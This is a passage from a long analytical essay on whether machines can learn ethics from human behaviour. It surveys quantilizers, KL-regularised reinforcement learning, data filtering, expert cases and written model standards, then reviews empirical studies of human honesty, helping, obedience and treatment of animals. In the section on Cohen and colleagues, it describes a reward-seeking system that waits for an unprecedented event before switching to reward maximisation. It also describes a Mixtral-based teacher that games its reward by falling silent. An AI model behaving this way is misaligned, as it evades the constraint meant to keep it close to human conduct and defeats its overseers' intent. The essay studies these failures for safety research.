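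He tested the idea on three computer games with deliberately misleading rewards. One game rewarded a simulated robot for leaning forward, although its true performance depended on moving forward and staying in the game longer. The maximiser learned to lean until it fell over. Quantilizers achieved better true performance than maximisers in all three games. In the leaning game, a quantilizer that imitated the top 1 per cent of demonstrations also did substantially better than plain imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game in which the theory guaranteed the quantilizer's performance. The tests are therefore better evidence for staying close to human behaviour than for selecting the highest-scoring part of it.

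MIRI also reported Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the factor of $1/q$ can multiply with each decision. A machine that chooses from the top 10 per cent at each of five steps could be up to 100,000 times as likely as a person to follow a particular harmful sequence. Carey avoids this by treating a complete policy as a single choice, but the designer then needs a distribution over complete policies.

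### The trouble with a learned model of people

Taylor's bound compares a quantilizer with the distribution it starts from. In practice, that distribution is likely to be a model learned from human data, and the model may give some probability to actions that no person would take. If the model gives such an action a probability of 1 in 1,000, a quantilizer that chooses from the top 1 per cent could take that action one time in ten.

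*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), by Cohen and colleagues including Bengio and Russell, examines this weakness in a closely related method. Developers of language models often train a system to collect reward while limiting its Kullback-Leibler divergence from a model that predicts human text. Ethics shaping uses the same measure to compare a robot with people.

A system can be close to the model without being close to people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of 1 per cent. A system that takes the action 1 per cent of the time can have zero divergence from the model, but its divergence from people is infinite because they never take that action.

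Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns how an idealised predictor of human behaviour handles unprecedented situations. The predictor considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Any hypothesis that fits the records can be altered by adding an instruction to start maximising the reward after some event that has never happened. Both versions make the same predictions until the event occurs, so they fit the records equally well. If the added instruction takes 20 bits of code, the altered hypothesis keeps at least about a millionth of the original's weight.

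A reward-seeking system can exploit this by waiting for the event and then switching to maximising reward. Its total divergence would be at most about 20 bits, even if the people in the records would never have switched. More data helps very little. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the records grow, the simplest event that has yet to happen becomes more complex only extremely slowly.

They also ran an experiment in which a system based on the language model Mixtral played a teacher and earned more reward when a simulated student's replies sounded more positive. The system's divergence from the original model over the whole conversation could not exceed 10 nats (units based on natural logarithms) in some runs and 20 in others. With 20 nats, the system learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the scoring program rated as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. With 10 nats,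 the system fell silent less consistently. Most of the divergence came early in the conversation, because once both parties had been silent for a while, the original model also predicted more silence.

A limit of 10 nats roughly corresponds to making something 22,000 times as likely. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would feature a teacher who repeatedly said nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the system stayed within 10 nats of the original model but moved further than that from real people. Another language model, GPT-3.5, rated the original model's conversations better than the 10-nat system's about 85 per cent of the time, and better than the 20-nat system's about 89 per cent of the time.

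The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. The theory depends partly on the claim that strategies with nearly the highest possible reward tend to be simple, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't verify this. They also didn't test a quantilizer. A quantilizer that chooses a complete course of action from the top 1 per cent can diverge from its starting distribution by at most $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, a much tighter limit than those in the experiment. But it would still inherit any mistakes in its model of people.

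Their proposed remedy is a more pessimistic model. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the people and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns to it. Where the hypotheses differ, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the machine asks a human for help. If the set contains the correct hypothesis, an action that people would never take gets a probability of zero. When they proposed the model, nobody had a practical way to build it.

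The remedy needs a narrower but stricter assumption than the premise that most people act ethically. The people only have to be trustworthy about the outcome the designer wants to prevent, but they must never bring it about. That assumption may be realistic when the outcome is someone seizing control of a power station. The remedy would not help prevent wrongs that people commit every day.

### Choosing whose behaviour counts

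A designer who doubts that most people behave well enough could train a system only on the behaviour of those who do. Hagendorff (2020), in *Ethical behavior in humans and machines*, proposes filtering training data by the ethical quality of the behaviour that produced it. He objects to the common practice of using as much behavioural data as possible, because it makes machines reflect the average behaviour of a whole population.

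His method relies on the tracking that websites and devices already do. Developers first decide what a machine should achieve, then identify traits that go with good conduct in that area. They use the tracking data to estimate who has those traits, and exclude or give less weight to data from everyone else. His criteria include:

- **Driving:** experience, quick reactions, and low levels of aggression and impulsivity. He adds that suitable drivers tend to be female.
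- **Writing:** professional authorship, strong language skills, and review by editors or other experts.
- **Web searches:** less weight for people who often use extremist search terms, visit low-quality sites or make many typing errors.
- **Social media:** slow and reflective use, higher education, and no political or religious extremism.
- **Shopping:** concern for health and the environment.

This assumes that the traits predict good conduct and that tracking can detect them. The evidence is stronger for some traits than for others. Hagendorff cites accident research that links aggression and impulsivity to crashes. But someone who makes many typing errors may have dyslexia or be writing in a second language, and neither is a moral failing. Hagendorff accepts that tracking will misjudge some individuals, but argues that this will degrade the trained model only if an overwhelming number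 are misjudged.

He concedes that the method violates privacy, but suggests using anonymous, aggregated data and tracking people no more than companies already do. He answers the charge of paternalism by saying that developers already build values into their products without asking users, and that it is better to choose those values carefully. He openly accepts a kind of discrimination, since the filter is meant to favour some people's behaviour. This is harder to accept for traits such as low income and poor mental health, which the research he cites also links to crashes. A filter that used those traits could leave a self-driving car with less data from the roads where poorer people drive.

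In *Why we need biased AI*, Fabi and Hagendorff (2022) defend the filter as a deliberate ethical bias, arguing that neutrality can itself be a contestable value. That is a fair point against designers who think that using everyone's data involves no value judgment, but it doesn't show which filter they should use instead.

Choosing a filter requires moral assumptions. Hagendorff thinks that these, such as the value of impulse control, openness and concern for others, are "hardly contested", and that moral intuitions are an adequate guide outside a few complicated cases. This is plausible for careful driving but much less so for political moderation, because whether a view counts as extreme depends partly on what other people think. A filter that favours moderates therefore reintroduces majority opinion. His trust in intuition here is also in some tension with his preference for social media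 data from people who are thinking slowly and deliberately.

Hagendorff expects that most people would agree with the goals behind his examples if companies published them. Although he rejects the majority's behaviour as a standard, he appeals to the majority's judgement to support his own standard. He therefore replaces the act reading of the majority premise with something close to the judgement reading.

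### Cases on which ethicists agree

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson took their standard from a much smaller group, applied ethicists, who work on practical moral problems. Their GenEth system learns from these ethicists' judgements. Vishwanath and colleagues classify it as a hybrid because it uses the experts' input to learn explicit rules for choosing between options in medical ethics.

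In a typical case, a patient refuses medication, and a care robot must either accept the refusal or notify a doctor. The designers describe each option by how far it satisfies or violates duties such as preventing harm and respecting the patient's autonomy. The program then looks for a general principle that gives the experts' answer in every case it was given, and can apply that principle to new cases. People can read and criticise the principle, unlike a record of frequencies.

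The Andersons need to assume that applied ethicists are right when they agree about a case, and that the agreed cases are similar enough to the ones the machine will handle. They don't need to assume anything about how most people, or even ethicists, behave. The assumption that ethicists are right when they agree is also a bridge claim, but it relies on expert agreement instead of common conduct. It is easier to defend because ethicists can give reasons that others can examine, but they can still all be wrong about the same thing, just as the members of a community can.

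The method is also less useful where ethicists disagree. In their contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), the Andersons recommend keeping humans involved in decisions when there is no agreement on the ethics. That limit is sensible for a care robot, which can call a nurse, but more restrictive for a machine that answers questions on every subject.

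### Written standards for language models

Developers of general-purpose language models have written standards for how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026. According to Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, it runs to 84 pages and is written mainly for Claude.

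Anthropic's constitution is a written standard, but it is less top-down than it looks because it contains few fixed rules for its length. Anthropic explained that a model needs to apply broad principles to show good judgement in new situations. Specific rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test, but a model can apply them badly in circumstances that nobody anticipated. The company therefore reserves absolute prohibitions, which it calls hard constraints, for some especially high-stakes behaviour.

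In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it hopes Claude will have good values and also be extremely good at its job, as a person can. This comparison relies on the reader already having some idea of what good values are. A language model learns much of what such words mean from text that people have written. That text can therefore influence how the model interprets a standard, even if nobody who wrote the standard assumed that most people act ethically.

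The developers have to assume that their own moral judgements are sound and that the model will interpret broad terms as they intended. They can examine their judgements by reading and debating the document, but they need to test the model's behaviour to see how it interprets the terms.

The table sets out where each design gets its ethics and what its designer must assume.

| Design | Source of ethics | Assumption needed |
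|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning, as Russell defends it | Wants inferred from people's choices, and a rule for combining them | Choices are good evidence of what people want, and the rule gives the right weight to everyone affected |
| Inverse reinforcement learning from experts | The expert's demonstrations | The expert acts ethically |
| Learning from stories | Stories that members of a culture tell | The stories reflect the culture's values, and those values are good |
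| Quantilizer | A written reward, and a distribution of human actions | The harms missing from the reward are small on average when people act, and the distribution is accurate |
| Pessimistic model of Cohen and colleagues | The conduct of trusted people | Those people never bring about the outcome in question, and the model's set of hypotheses includes the correct one |
| Hagendorff's data filter | The behaviour of selected people | Measurable traits predict good conduct, and the selection criteria are morally sound |
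| The Andersons' expert cases | Judgements on which applied ethicists agree | Ethicists are right when they agree, and new cases resemble the agreed ones |
| Written standards | The developer's document, as the model interprets it | The developer's moral judgements are sound, and the model understands them as intended |

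## What studies of human conduct have found

The people in Wu and Lin's simulations acted ethically because they were programmed to. Psychologists and economists have studied what real people do when they can lie for money, ignore a stranger in trouble or follow a harmful order. These studies are a fair test of the factual side of the majority premise because few people dispute their moral assumptions, such as that cheating for money is wrong and that a passerby should at least ask whether someone slumped in a doorway is all right.

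### Lying for money

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 experimental studies and found that people lie surprisingly little. Economists had assumed for decades that people would misreport private information whenever they gained from it. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) combined 565 experiments that used four kinds of game, and found that about half the participants lied in three of the four games.

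| Game | How a participant can lie | Average share who lied |
|---|---|---|
| Sender–receiver | Tell another player that the worse option for that player is the better one | 51% |
| Coin flip | Lose a private toss and report a win | 30% of those who lost |
| Die roll | Report a better-paid number than the one rolled | At most 52% |
| Matrix | Claim to have solved more number puzzles than one did | 48% |

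Both findings can be true. These people were honest compared with the economists' prediction that everyone will lie as much as possible. But a designer who expected nearly all of them to act rightly, as Wu and Lin's setting of 95 per cent implies, would be badly wrong.

Many liars also claimed less than they could have. In a die-roll game that pays $1 a point, honest reports would average $3.50, and anyone could claim $6 by reporting a six. The average result in Gerlach and colleagues' study corresponds to a claim of $4.24, so participants took about 30 per cent of the extra money that lying could bring.

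Experimenters usually can't see the rolls, so they infer the number of liars from the totals. A fair die shows its lowest number about 17 per cent of the time. If only 8 per cent of participants report that number, slightly more than half of those who rolled it must have claimed a higher one. These participants had the most to gain by lying, so the figure for die rolls is an upper limit.

How strongly the coin-flip results support the claim that most acts are right depends on which acts one counts. On average, about 66 per cent of participants reported a win, when 50 per cent should have had one. About 84 reports in 100 were therefore true, but 50 of those came from winners, who had no reason to lie. Among the losers, only about 70 per cent reported honestly. A general record of human behaviour is full of acts like the winners' reports, which are right but which people had no reason to avoid.

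In the sender–receiver games, the average split between honesty and lying is uncomfortably close to the near-even kind that ethics shaping turns into near-certainty. Results varied a lot between experiments, so any particular group may not have split this way. Honesty would win easily in some experiments and lying in others.

The main criticism of the averages also concerns this variation. Writers at the research blog Data Colada argue that even studies in which people privately flip a coin and report the result are too different to compare or combine meaningfully. Gerlach and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, meaning that striking results are more likely to be published. Correcting for this raised their estimate of dishonesty in sender–receiver games and lowered their estimate of the share of liars in coin-flip games. I would therefore put little weight on whether a figure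 is 48 or 52 per cent.

Participants lied more often in laboratory experiments (49 per cent) than online or by telephone (41 per cent) or in the field (26 per cent). Researchers used coin flips more often in the field, which explains part of the gap, but a difference of 15 percentage points remained after Gerlach and colleagues adjusted for the type of game and other factors. Universities supplied the participants for about 77 per cent of the experiments, and the median age was 24.

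In laboratory games other than sender–receiver games, the money usually comes from the experimenter, so cheating has no obvious victim. In sender–receiver games where lying cost another player money, the share of false messages was about one percentage point lower for each extra dollar that player had at stake. Laboratory games are good evidence that many people will cheat a little when they think nobody can tell and nobody in particular gets hurt, but much weaker evidence about how people treat a customer or a neighbour.

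### Lost wallets

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment that tested honesty among people who didn't know they were being studied. Research assistants handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. They gave each wallet to an employee at the counter of a bank, hotel, museum, post office or public office, said they had found it in the street, asked the employee to take care of it, and left. Each wallet was a transparent card case with a key, a grocery list and business cards that gave the owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers recorded whether anyone emailed the owner within 100 days.

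Employees reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with money. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, where the researchers also tried a larger sum of about $94, employees reported 46 per cent of the wallets with no money, 61 per cent of those with the small sum and 72 per cent of those with the large one.

Fear of getting caught doesn't seem to explain this pattern. Security cameras and onlookers made no meaningful difference to it, and in a sample of reported wallets that the researchers collected, more than 98 per cent of the money was still there. Cohn and colleagues attribute the pattern to concern for the owner and reluctance to see oneself as a thief. People were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it contained a key, which is useful only to the owner. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like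 stealing if it held more money.

The researchers asked 299 members of the public to predict the American results. On average, they expected reporting to fall from 73 per cent with no money to 55 per cent with the large sum, but it rose. Leading academic economists also failed to predict this. A designer who relies on intuition to decide how reliably people act ethically, as Wu and Lin did, may therefore misjudge when people are most likely to do so.

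Shaul Shalvi, who wrote a commentary on the experiment for *Science*, told Scientific American that it measures behaviour people may encounter in the real world. This is its main advantage over a die-roll game. But the experiment counted only emails as reports, so an employee who put the wallet in a drawer for the owner to collect would count as not having reported it. Someone who ignored an empty wallet may have been lazy or busy, which is a smaller failing than theft. The participants were also at work, behind a counter, and might treat a wallet they found on the pavement differently.

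Even so, the results are a problem for a machine that copies the most common act. Across the 40 countries, most employees did nothing about a wallet without money, while a narrow majority reported one that contained $13.45. Average reporting rates ranged from 14 to 76 per cent by country. A reception robot that learned from local staff would contact the owner in some countries and ignore the wallet in others, although its duty to the owner is presumably much the same everywhere.

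### Helping someone in a doorway

In December 1970, students at Princeton Theological Seminary walked through an alley past a shabbily dressed man who sat slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. He was part of an experiment reported in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973). The experiment was modelled on the biblical parable of the Good Samaritan, in which two religious officials pass an injured traveller and a third man stops to help.

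In the 1973 study "From Jerusalem to Jericho", seminary students thought they were going to another building to record a short talk, either on the parable of the Good Samaritan or on jobs for seminary graduates. On the way, they passed a man slumped in a doorway. An assistant had told some of them that they were already late, some that the next person was ready for them, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. Of the 40 students analysed, 16 offered help, including a few who only told someone else about the man. The share who helped was 63 per cent among those with time to spare, 45 per cent in the middle group and 10 per cent among those who thought they were late.

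These students had chosen to train for religious work, and half of them were preparing to speak about a parable that praises stopping to help. Of that half, 53 per cent helped, compared with 29 per cent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 40 people the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hurry had a much larger effect, though that finding also rests on small groups, since only ten students were in the greatest hurry.

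Lyons-Padilla, who summarised the experiment for a Stanford University website, suggests that people with time to spare can pursue several goals in order of importance and notice more of their surroundings. On this account, some of the late students may have wanted to help but put their appointment first, while others may hardly have seen the man. Darley and Batson's scale separated students who failed to notice that he might need help from those who noticed and did nothing. Both groups outwardly behaved the same way, so the researchers sometimes needed a questionnaire to tell them apart.

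If the supermarket robot learned from shoppers who were late, it would learn to ignore people in trouble. Its task reward penalises delay, which would also discourage it from stopping to help.

### Stepping into a fight

Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2019) warn in *The Helpful Bystander* that asking people whether they would step into a violent conflict may not accurately predict what they would do. Street camera footage shows what people actually do. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of them, for example by calming someone down, blocking an attacker or comforting a victim.

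This result is much more encouraging than that of the seminary experiment, but Philpot and colleagues counted conflicts in which somebody helped, rather than people who helped. Most bystanders did not intervene. The average conflict had about 16 of them, and fewer than four stepped in. If each of 16 people independently had only a 14 per cent chance of stepping in, a victim would still have about a 91 per cent chance of getting help.

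The other twelve did not necessarily act wrongly, because once three people are holding two fighters apart, a fourth may get in the way. What each person should do depends on what everyone else is doing, so a large group can behave well even though most of its members stand still. A robot that copied what most individuals do would stand still even when nobody else had stepped forward.

The footage also has no sound, so the researchers could not count people who shouted at the fighters to stop or said they were calling the police. They left out aggressive interventions. But they counted everyone except the two original opponents as a bystander, so some of the helpers may have been friends rather than strangers. Most of the cameras covered city-centre nightlife, where some people had probably been drinking. Earlier research using other sources produced very different figures, from bystander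 mediation in 10.8 per cent of cases in one set of official assault files to intervention in 73.8 per cent in another.

Philpot and colleagues found no significant difference between the three cities, even though people feel less safe in public in Cape Town. Countries that differ in one kind of conduct may therefore be alike in another, although three city centres are a much narrower sample than the 40 countries of the wallet experiment.

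### Obeying harmful orders

In the early 1960s, Stanley Milgram ran experiments at Yale to study what people do when someone in authority tells them to hurt a stranger. An experimenter told each volunteer to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the first version that Milgram published, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the last switch, at 450 volts.

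Small changes to the set-up produced very different results. With the victim in the same room, 16 of 40 participants went to the end. When two more actors, posing as volunteers, refused to continue, only 4 of 40 participants went to the end.

Jerry Burger published a partial repeat of Milgram's obedience experiment in 2009. To protect his volunteers, he stopped the experiment once they had shown whether they would go beyond 150 volts, where the victim first demands to leave. About 70 per cent were willing to go on, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's equivalent version. The high rate of obedience was therefore not just a product of the early 1960s.

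It is less certain how many of Milgram's volunteers believed the shocks were real. In 2020, Gina Perry and colleagues reported an unpublished analysis by one of his assistants. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, volunteers who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who had doubts. Some of the obedience may have come from people who suspected nobody was getting hurt.

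People routinely take instructions from someone in charge, although a defender of the assumption that most people act ethically could fairly object that a laboratory with a shock machine is hardly a normal setting. A machine that learns from workplaces would have many examples of people following instructions, but those records would not show whether the same people would have refused a worse order.

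### Good and bad deeds in daily life

In a 2014 study of morality outside the laboratory, Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues signalled 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their phones several times a day for three days. Each time, they asked whether the person had committed, experienced, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. Participants reported one in more than a quarter of their replies.

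This method can cover behavior in homes and offices without cameras, and asking about only the past hour reduces forgetting. But the participants decided for themselves what counted as moral. They reported doing more good deeds than bad ones, while the acts they heard about from others were more often bad. People may behave better than gossip suggests, or they may overlook their own faults. They also won't report a habit they see nothing wrong with, and many people see nothing wrong with buying factory-farmed meat. The study is good evidence that moral events are common in ordinary life, but it can't establish what share of acts are right.

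### Rolling through stop signs

Drivers often roll slowly through a stop sign when they see that the road is clear. In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the United States because its experimental driving software did the same. The software could roll through junctions where every road had a stop sign, at up to 5.6 miles per hour, if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature, which it removed with a software update.

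Tesla specified the conditions for rolling through a junction, so its cars did not learn the behaviour from data. The case is still a useful test for methods that learn from common conduct. At a junction where most drivers roll through when the law requires them to stop, ethics shaping could reward a car for doing the same and penalise it for stopping.

There is a case for letting a self-driving car roll through a stop, since other drivers expect it and a full stop on an empty road may seem pointless. But the law requires a full stop partly because drivers can be wrong about whether the road is empty, and so can a car's sensors. A software mistake can also affect every car that runs it. Even someone who thinks a careful human driver does nothing seriously wrong by rolling through could reasonably want a stricter rule for self-driving cars.

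### How much depends on the situation

Ralph Hertwig, one of the researchers behind *The Truth About Lies*, concluded in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying* that dishonesty interacts systematically with people's surroundings and is not simply an individual characteristic. Darley and Batson cite a 1928 finding that someone who was honest in one situation was not particularly likely to be honest in the next. This makes it hard to confirm that most people usually act rightly, because researchers would need to follow the same people through many situations, including tempting ones.

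The claim that most acts are right is easier to believe, since much of daily life involves no temptation or emergency. But ethics shaping needs the most common act to be right in each situation, and the evidence for that is much less favourable. What most people do can depend on whether a wallet contains a little money, whether they are late for an appointment, or whether they see two other people refuse an order.

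A designer could respond by dividing situations more finely, which can reverse the result. In the seminary experiment, 24 of the 40 students walked on without helping and 16 helped, so Wu and Lin's formula would favour walking on by about 17 billion to 1. But among the eight students with time to spare, five helped and three did not, so the formula would favour helping by 361 to 1.

Finer divisions need far more data, though. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the person is in a hurry or someone else is already helping, produce 1,024 possible situations, many of which will be rare. Some of the most important features also don't appear in footage. For example, a recording of a man walking quickly past a doorway wouldn't show that an assistant had just told him he was late.

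Even with better data, the designer would have to choose whose conduct a robot should learn from. A delivery robot with a deadline most resembles the students who were late, so it would learn from their records to walk on. The designer could instead have it learn from people with time to spare, on the grounds that a late parcel is no excuse for ignoring someone who may be ill. The designer would have to make that moral assumption before the robot could learn the right behavior from the records.

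## The treatment of animals as a counterexample

Singer and Tse use the example of buying a supermarket chicken to reject Wu and Lin's assumption that most people act ethically. People who lie about a coin toss usually know that lying is wrong, but most people who buy the chicken see nothing wrong with it. If buying it is wrong, a machine will be misled both by records of what people do and by their opinions about it.

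### The argument in steps

Singer and Tse spend only a few sentences on Wu and Lin, but those sentences rest on a longer argument about farming:

1. Most people buy factory-farmed animal products if they can find and afford them.
2. Factory farming makes animals suffer greatly for a benefit that is trivial to most buyers, so the harm is unnecessary.
3. It is wrong to cause unnecessary harm to animals, or to pay others to cause it.
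4. Most people therefore act wrongly in this part of their lives, and the majority premise fails for the treatment of animals.

The first step is a factual assumption and the third is a moral one. The second is partly each, since observation can show how a hen lives but not how much suffering a cheaper egg is worth. Singer and Tse cautiously conclude that the purchases are "ethically dubious".

The evidence for the first step is strong in rich countries. Norcross (2004) wrote in *Puppies, Pigs, and People* that most of the chicken, veal, beef and pork Americans eat comes from farms that confine animals intensively. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has estimated from agricultural census data that about 99 per cent of farmed animals in the United States live on factory farms. In a 2023 Gallup poll, 4 per cent of Americans called themselves vegetarian and 1 per cent vegan.

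For the second step, Singer and Tse describe the conditions on these farms. Caged laying hens cannot fully spread their wings. Breeders have made meat chickens grow so fast that their immature legs hurt for the last weeks of their lives. In return, most buyers get a taste they prefer or a lower price. It is harder to call the harm unnecessary when a buyer has several food allergies or only one small shop nearby, but few buyers in rich countries are in that position.

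### The number of animals

Singer and Tse put the annual number of factory-farmed animals at more than 70 billion mammals and birds and nearly 100 billion fish. Their figure for mammals and birds comes from worldwide slaughter statistics, which also include animals from other kinds of farm. The number of mammals and birds slaughtered each year has since grown to more than 80 billion, about ten for every person alive. If the Sentience Institute is right that roughly three-quarters of farmed land animals live on factory farms, about 60 billion of these animals are factory-farmed. Fish are harder to count because the industry reports them by weight. Researchers who converted the weights into numbers of fish estimated that fish farms killed between 78 and 171 billion in 2019.

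These numbers help us judge how serious the error would be, but they don't refute every reading of the majority premise. Buying and eating factory-farmed food may be only a few of the choices people make in a day, so most acts could still be right, and most people could still usually act rightly. The situation reading would fail, because the most common act at the meat counter would be wrong. The judgement reading would also fail if most people think these purchases are acceptable.

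### What people say, vote for and buy

Opinion about farm animals is less settled than the sales figures suggest. In a 2017 Sentience Institute survey, about half of American adults supported a ban on factory farming, and 75 per cent said they usually bought products from humanely treated animals. If 99 per cent of the country's farmed animals live on factory farms, few of that 75 per cent can have been right.

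There is a similar gap between how people vote and what they buy. In 2008, about 63 per cent of Californian voters supported Proposition 2, which outlawed cages too small for a hen to spread her wings. Most eggs on sale in the state at the time came from caged hens. Some voters may have been hypocritical or not thought about the price. Others may have reasoned that a law would change conditions for millions of hens, while buying more expensive eggs would change very little. A machine trained on ballots would give more weight to hens' welfare than one trained on shopping receipts, even if both came from the same people.

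*Speciesist bias in AI* (Hagendorff, Bossert, Tse and Singer, 2022) describes how most people share the intuition that cruelty to animals is bad, but have to suppress it to accept how farms treat animals. They use euphemisms, point to worse harms elsewhere, and spread the responsibility among farmers, politicians and other shoppers. They also look for information that fits what they already believe. The public rarely sees the farms, which makes the intuition easier to suppress.

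Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. In 2019, Lucius Caviola, Jim Everett and Nadira Faber published a questionnaire that measures how strongly a person holds speciesist views. Scores changed little over four weeks and helped to predict people's food choices and whether they would give money or time to help animals. People valued some species less than others even after the researchers accounted for beliefs about the animals' intelligence and capacity to feel. Those with higher scores also tended to score higher on racism, sexism and homophobia. This correlation suggests that the attitudes share a psychological basis, but it doesn't show that speciesism is wrong, since a harmless attitude could also correlate with harmful ones.

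Adults favor humans over animals more strongly than children do. In two studies published in 2021, Matti Wilks, Caviola and colleagues asked 622 adults and children aged five to nine whom to save when they could not save everyone. Almost all the adults chose one human over even 100 dogs or 100 pigs. Children often chose several dogs over one human, and most chose ten pigs over one human. The researchers concluded that people probably learn this strong preference for humans from those around them.

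The results count against treating the adult view as a fixed part of human nature. They don't show that the children are right, because children also believe many things they are better off outgrowing. The adults' answers don't justify factory farming either. Someone can save a human before 100 pigs in an emergency and still think it wrong to confine a pig for life to make bacon cheaper.

### Fred and the puppies

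Singer and Tse hold that similar interests deserve equal consideration whatever the species, so an animal's pain matters as much as a similar human pain. Many people reject this view, but the argument against factory farming doesn't depend on it. Singer and Tse address their argument to anyone who thinks that animals' interests matter to some extent. If a hen's pain counted for a tenth as much as a similar human pain, months of it could still outweigh the benefit of a slightly cheaper meal.

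Norcross tries to show that most people already hold moral beliefs that imply factory farming is wrong. He imagines a man called Fred who can no longer taste chocolate properly after a car accident. Fred learns that puppies produce the hormone he needs, but only after long and severe suffering. He keeps 26 puppies in small cages in his basement, mutilates them without anaesthetic, and kills each one after 26 weeks to get a week's supply of the hormone. At his trial, Fred explains that he takes no pleasure in the suffering and would gladly use a painless method if one existed.

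Norcross expects nearly everyone to condemn Fred. He asks what separates Fred from someone who knows how factory farms work and buys their meat for the taste. Fred would have no excuse even if he paid someone else to do the cutting, or if the suffering were only a side effect of making the hormone, as it is a side effect of farming cheaply.

The remaining difference is between puppies and farm animals. Dogs may be smarter than chickens, but it is much more doubtful that they are smarter than pigs, and choosing unusually stupid puppies would not excuse Fred. People do care more about puppies, but Norcross replies that if moral status depended on such feelings, Fred would do nothing wrong in a country where people felt differently about dogs. His example was South Korea, where people raised dogs for food. In 2024, the South Korean parliament voted to end the dog meat trade from 2027. If moral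 status depended on sympathy, hurting a dog there would have become wrong only as public feeling changed.

One can still reject the argument by holding, as Immanuel Kant did, that animals have no moral claims of their own. On this view, cruelty to animals is bad mainly because it makes people callous towards each other. Fred's cruelty might then be worse than a shopper's purchase, because hurting the puppies himself could make him more callous. But many people who condemn Fred would say that he wronged the puppies, so they need another reason to reject the argument.

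Norcross's argument relies on majority judgement, since he starts from a verdict he expects nearly everyone to share. If he is right, people's verdict on Fred conflicts with their verdict on supermarket meat, and counting opinions can't show which one they should give up. Someone could decide that Fred did less wrong than it first seemed, although few people would find that attractive. Hagendorff and colleagues think that arguments should replace people's intuitions about which animals they may eat. When he proposed his data filter, Hagendorff had treated moral intuition as an adequate guide in most cases, so this is a change of emphasis for him.

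### Whether one purchase makes a difference

A shopper might agree that factory farming is wrong but say that the industry is too large for one customer's purchases to affect. If so, those purchases harm no animal, and perhaps most people do nothing wrong by buying the industry's products.

Norcross gives two replies. In the first, a restaurant serves a chocolate mousse that gets its flavour from the hormone of tortured puppies. The hormone industry is so large that one diner's order makes no difference to it. Norcross thinks a decent person who knew this still wouldn't order the mousse.

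His second reply is that one purchase can make a difference. He supposes that an average American chicken eater consumes 25 chickens a year and that the industry cuts production only when another 10,000 people stop eating chicken. One person who stops has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the one who triggers the cut, but the cut would be 250,000 chickens a year. For a threshold of $n$ people, the expected reduction is

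$$\frac{1}{n}\times 25n = 25$$

A less responsive industry doesn't change the expected number of animals spared, because each person is less likely to trigger a cut in production but the cut is proportionally larger. Norcross compares the small chance of a large harm with a missing life jacket on an aeroplane, which would outrage passengers even though they would almost certainly never need one. He adds that someone who gives up meat without completing a group of 10,000 still brings the next cut closer, and may persuade other people to do the same.

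Norcross's calculation depends on the assumption that the chance of triggering a cut shrinks only as fast as the cut grows, which he doesn't defend in detail. If shops and processors absorbed small falls in demand as waste, the chance of triggering a cut of 250,000 might be 1 in 100,000, and the expected reduction would be 2.5 chickens instead of 25. Price changes also reduce the effect, because when one person stops buying, the price falls slightly and others buy a little more. The agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk estimated in 2011 that giving up a pound of chicken reduces total consumption by about three-quarters of a pound. On that estimate, Norcross's figure of 25 becomes about 19.

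The objection is much weaker when a machine does the shopping. If 10,000 households use the same automated shopper and its developer changes what it buys by default, demand could immediately fall by 250,000 chickens a year. The developer can't argue, as a single shopper perhaps can, that the change is too small to affect the industry.

### Wrong acts and blameless people

Many people who buy factory-farmed food may not deserve blame. They grew up with it, their friends eat it, and the packaging doesn't show the farm. Norcross accepts that ignorance can be an excuse and limits his challenge to people who know at least something about how the animals live.

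But an excuse doesn't make an act right. A host who serves a cake containing nuts to a guest whose allergy nobody mentioned may be blameless, but a kitchen robot should not learn to serve that cake to that guest. If "behaving ethically" meant behaving without blame, most people might behave ethically even if their purchases were wrong. The majority premise would then be no use to Wu and Lin, because they need people's acts as examples of what a machine should do, and a blameless mistake is an example of what it shouldn't do. The designer, who has studied the problem and chosen the data, may also have less of an excuse than the shoppers.

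### Universal guidelines and reptiles on the road

Wu and Lin have a better defence, because they limited their method to norms that practically everyone follows and that don't depend on the machine's task. People disagree about meat, and choosing food is part of a shopping robot's task, so Wu and Lin could say their assumption never covered buying meat.

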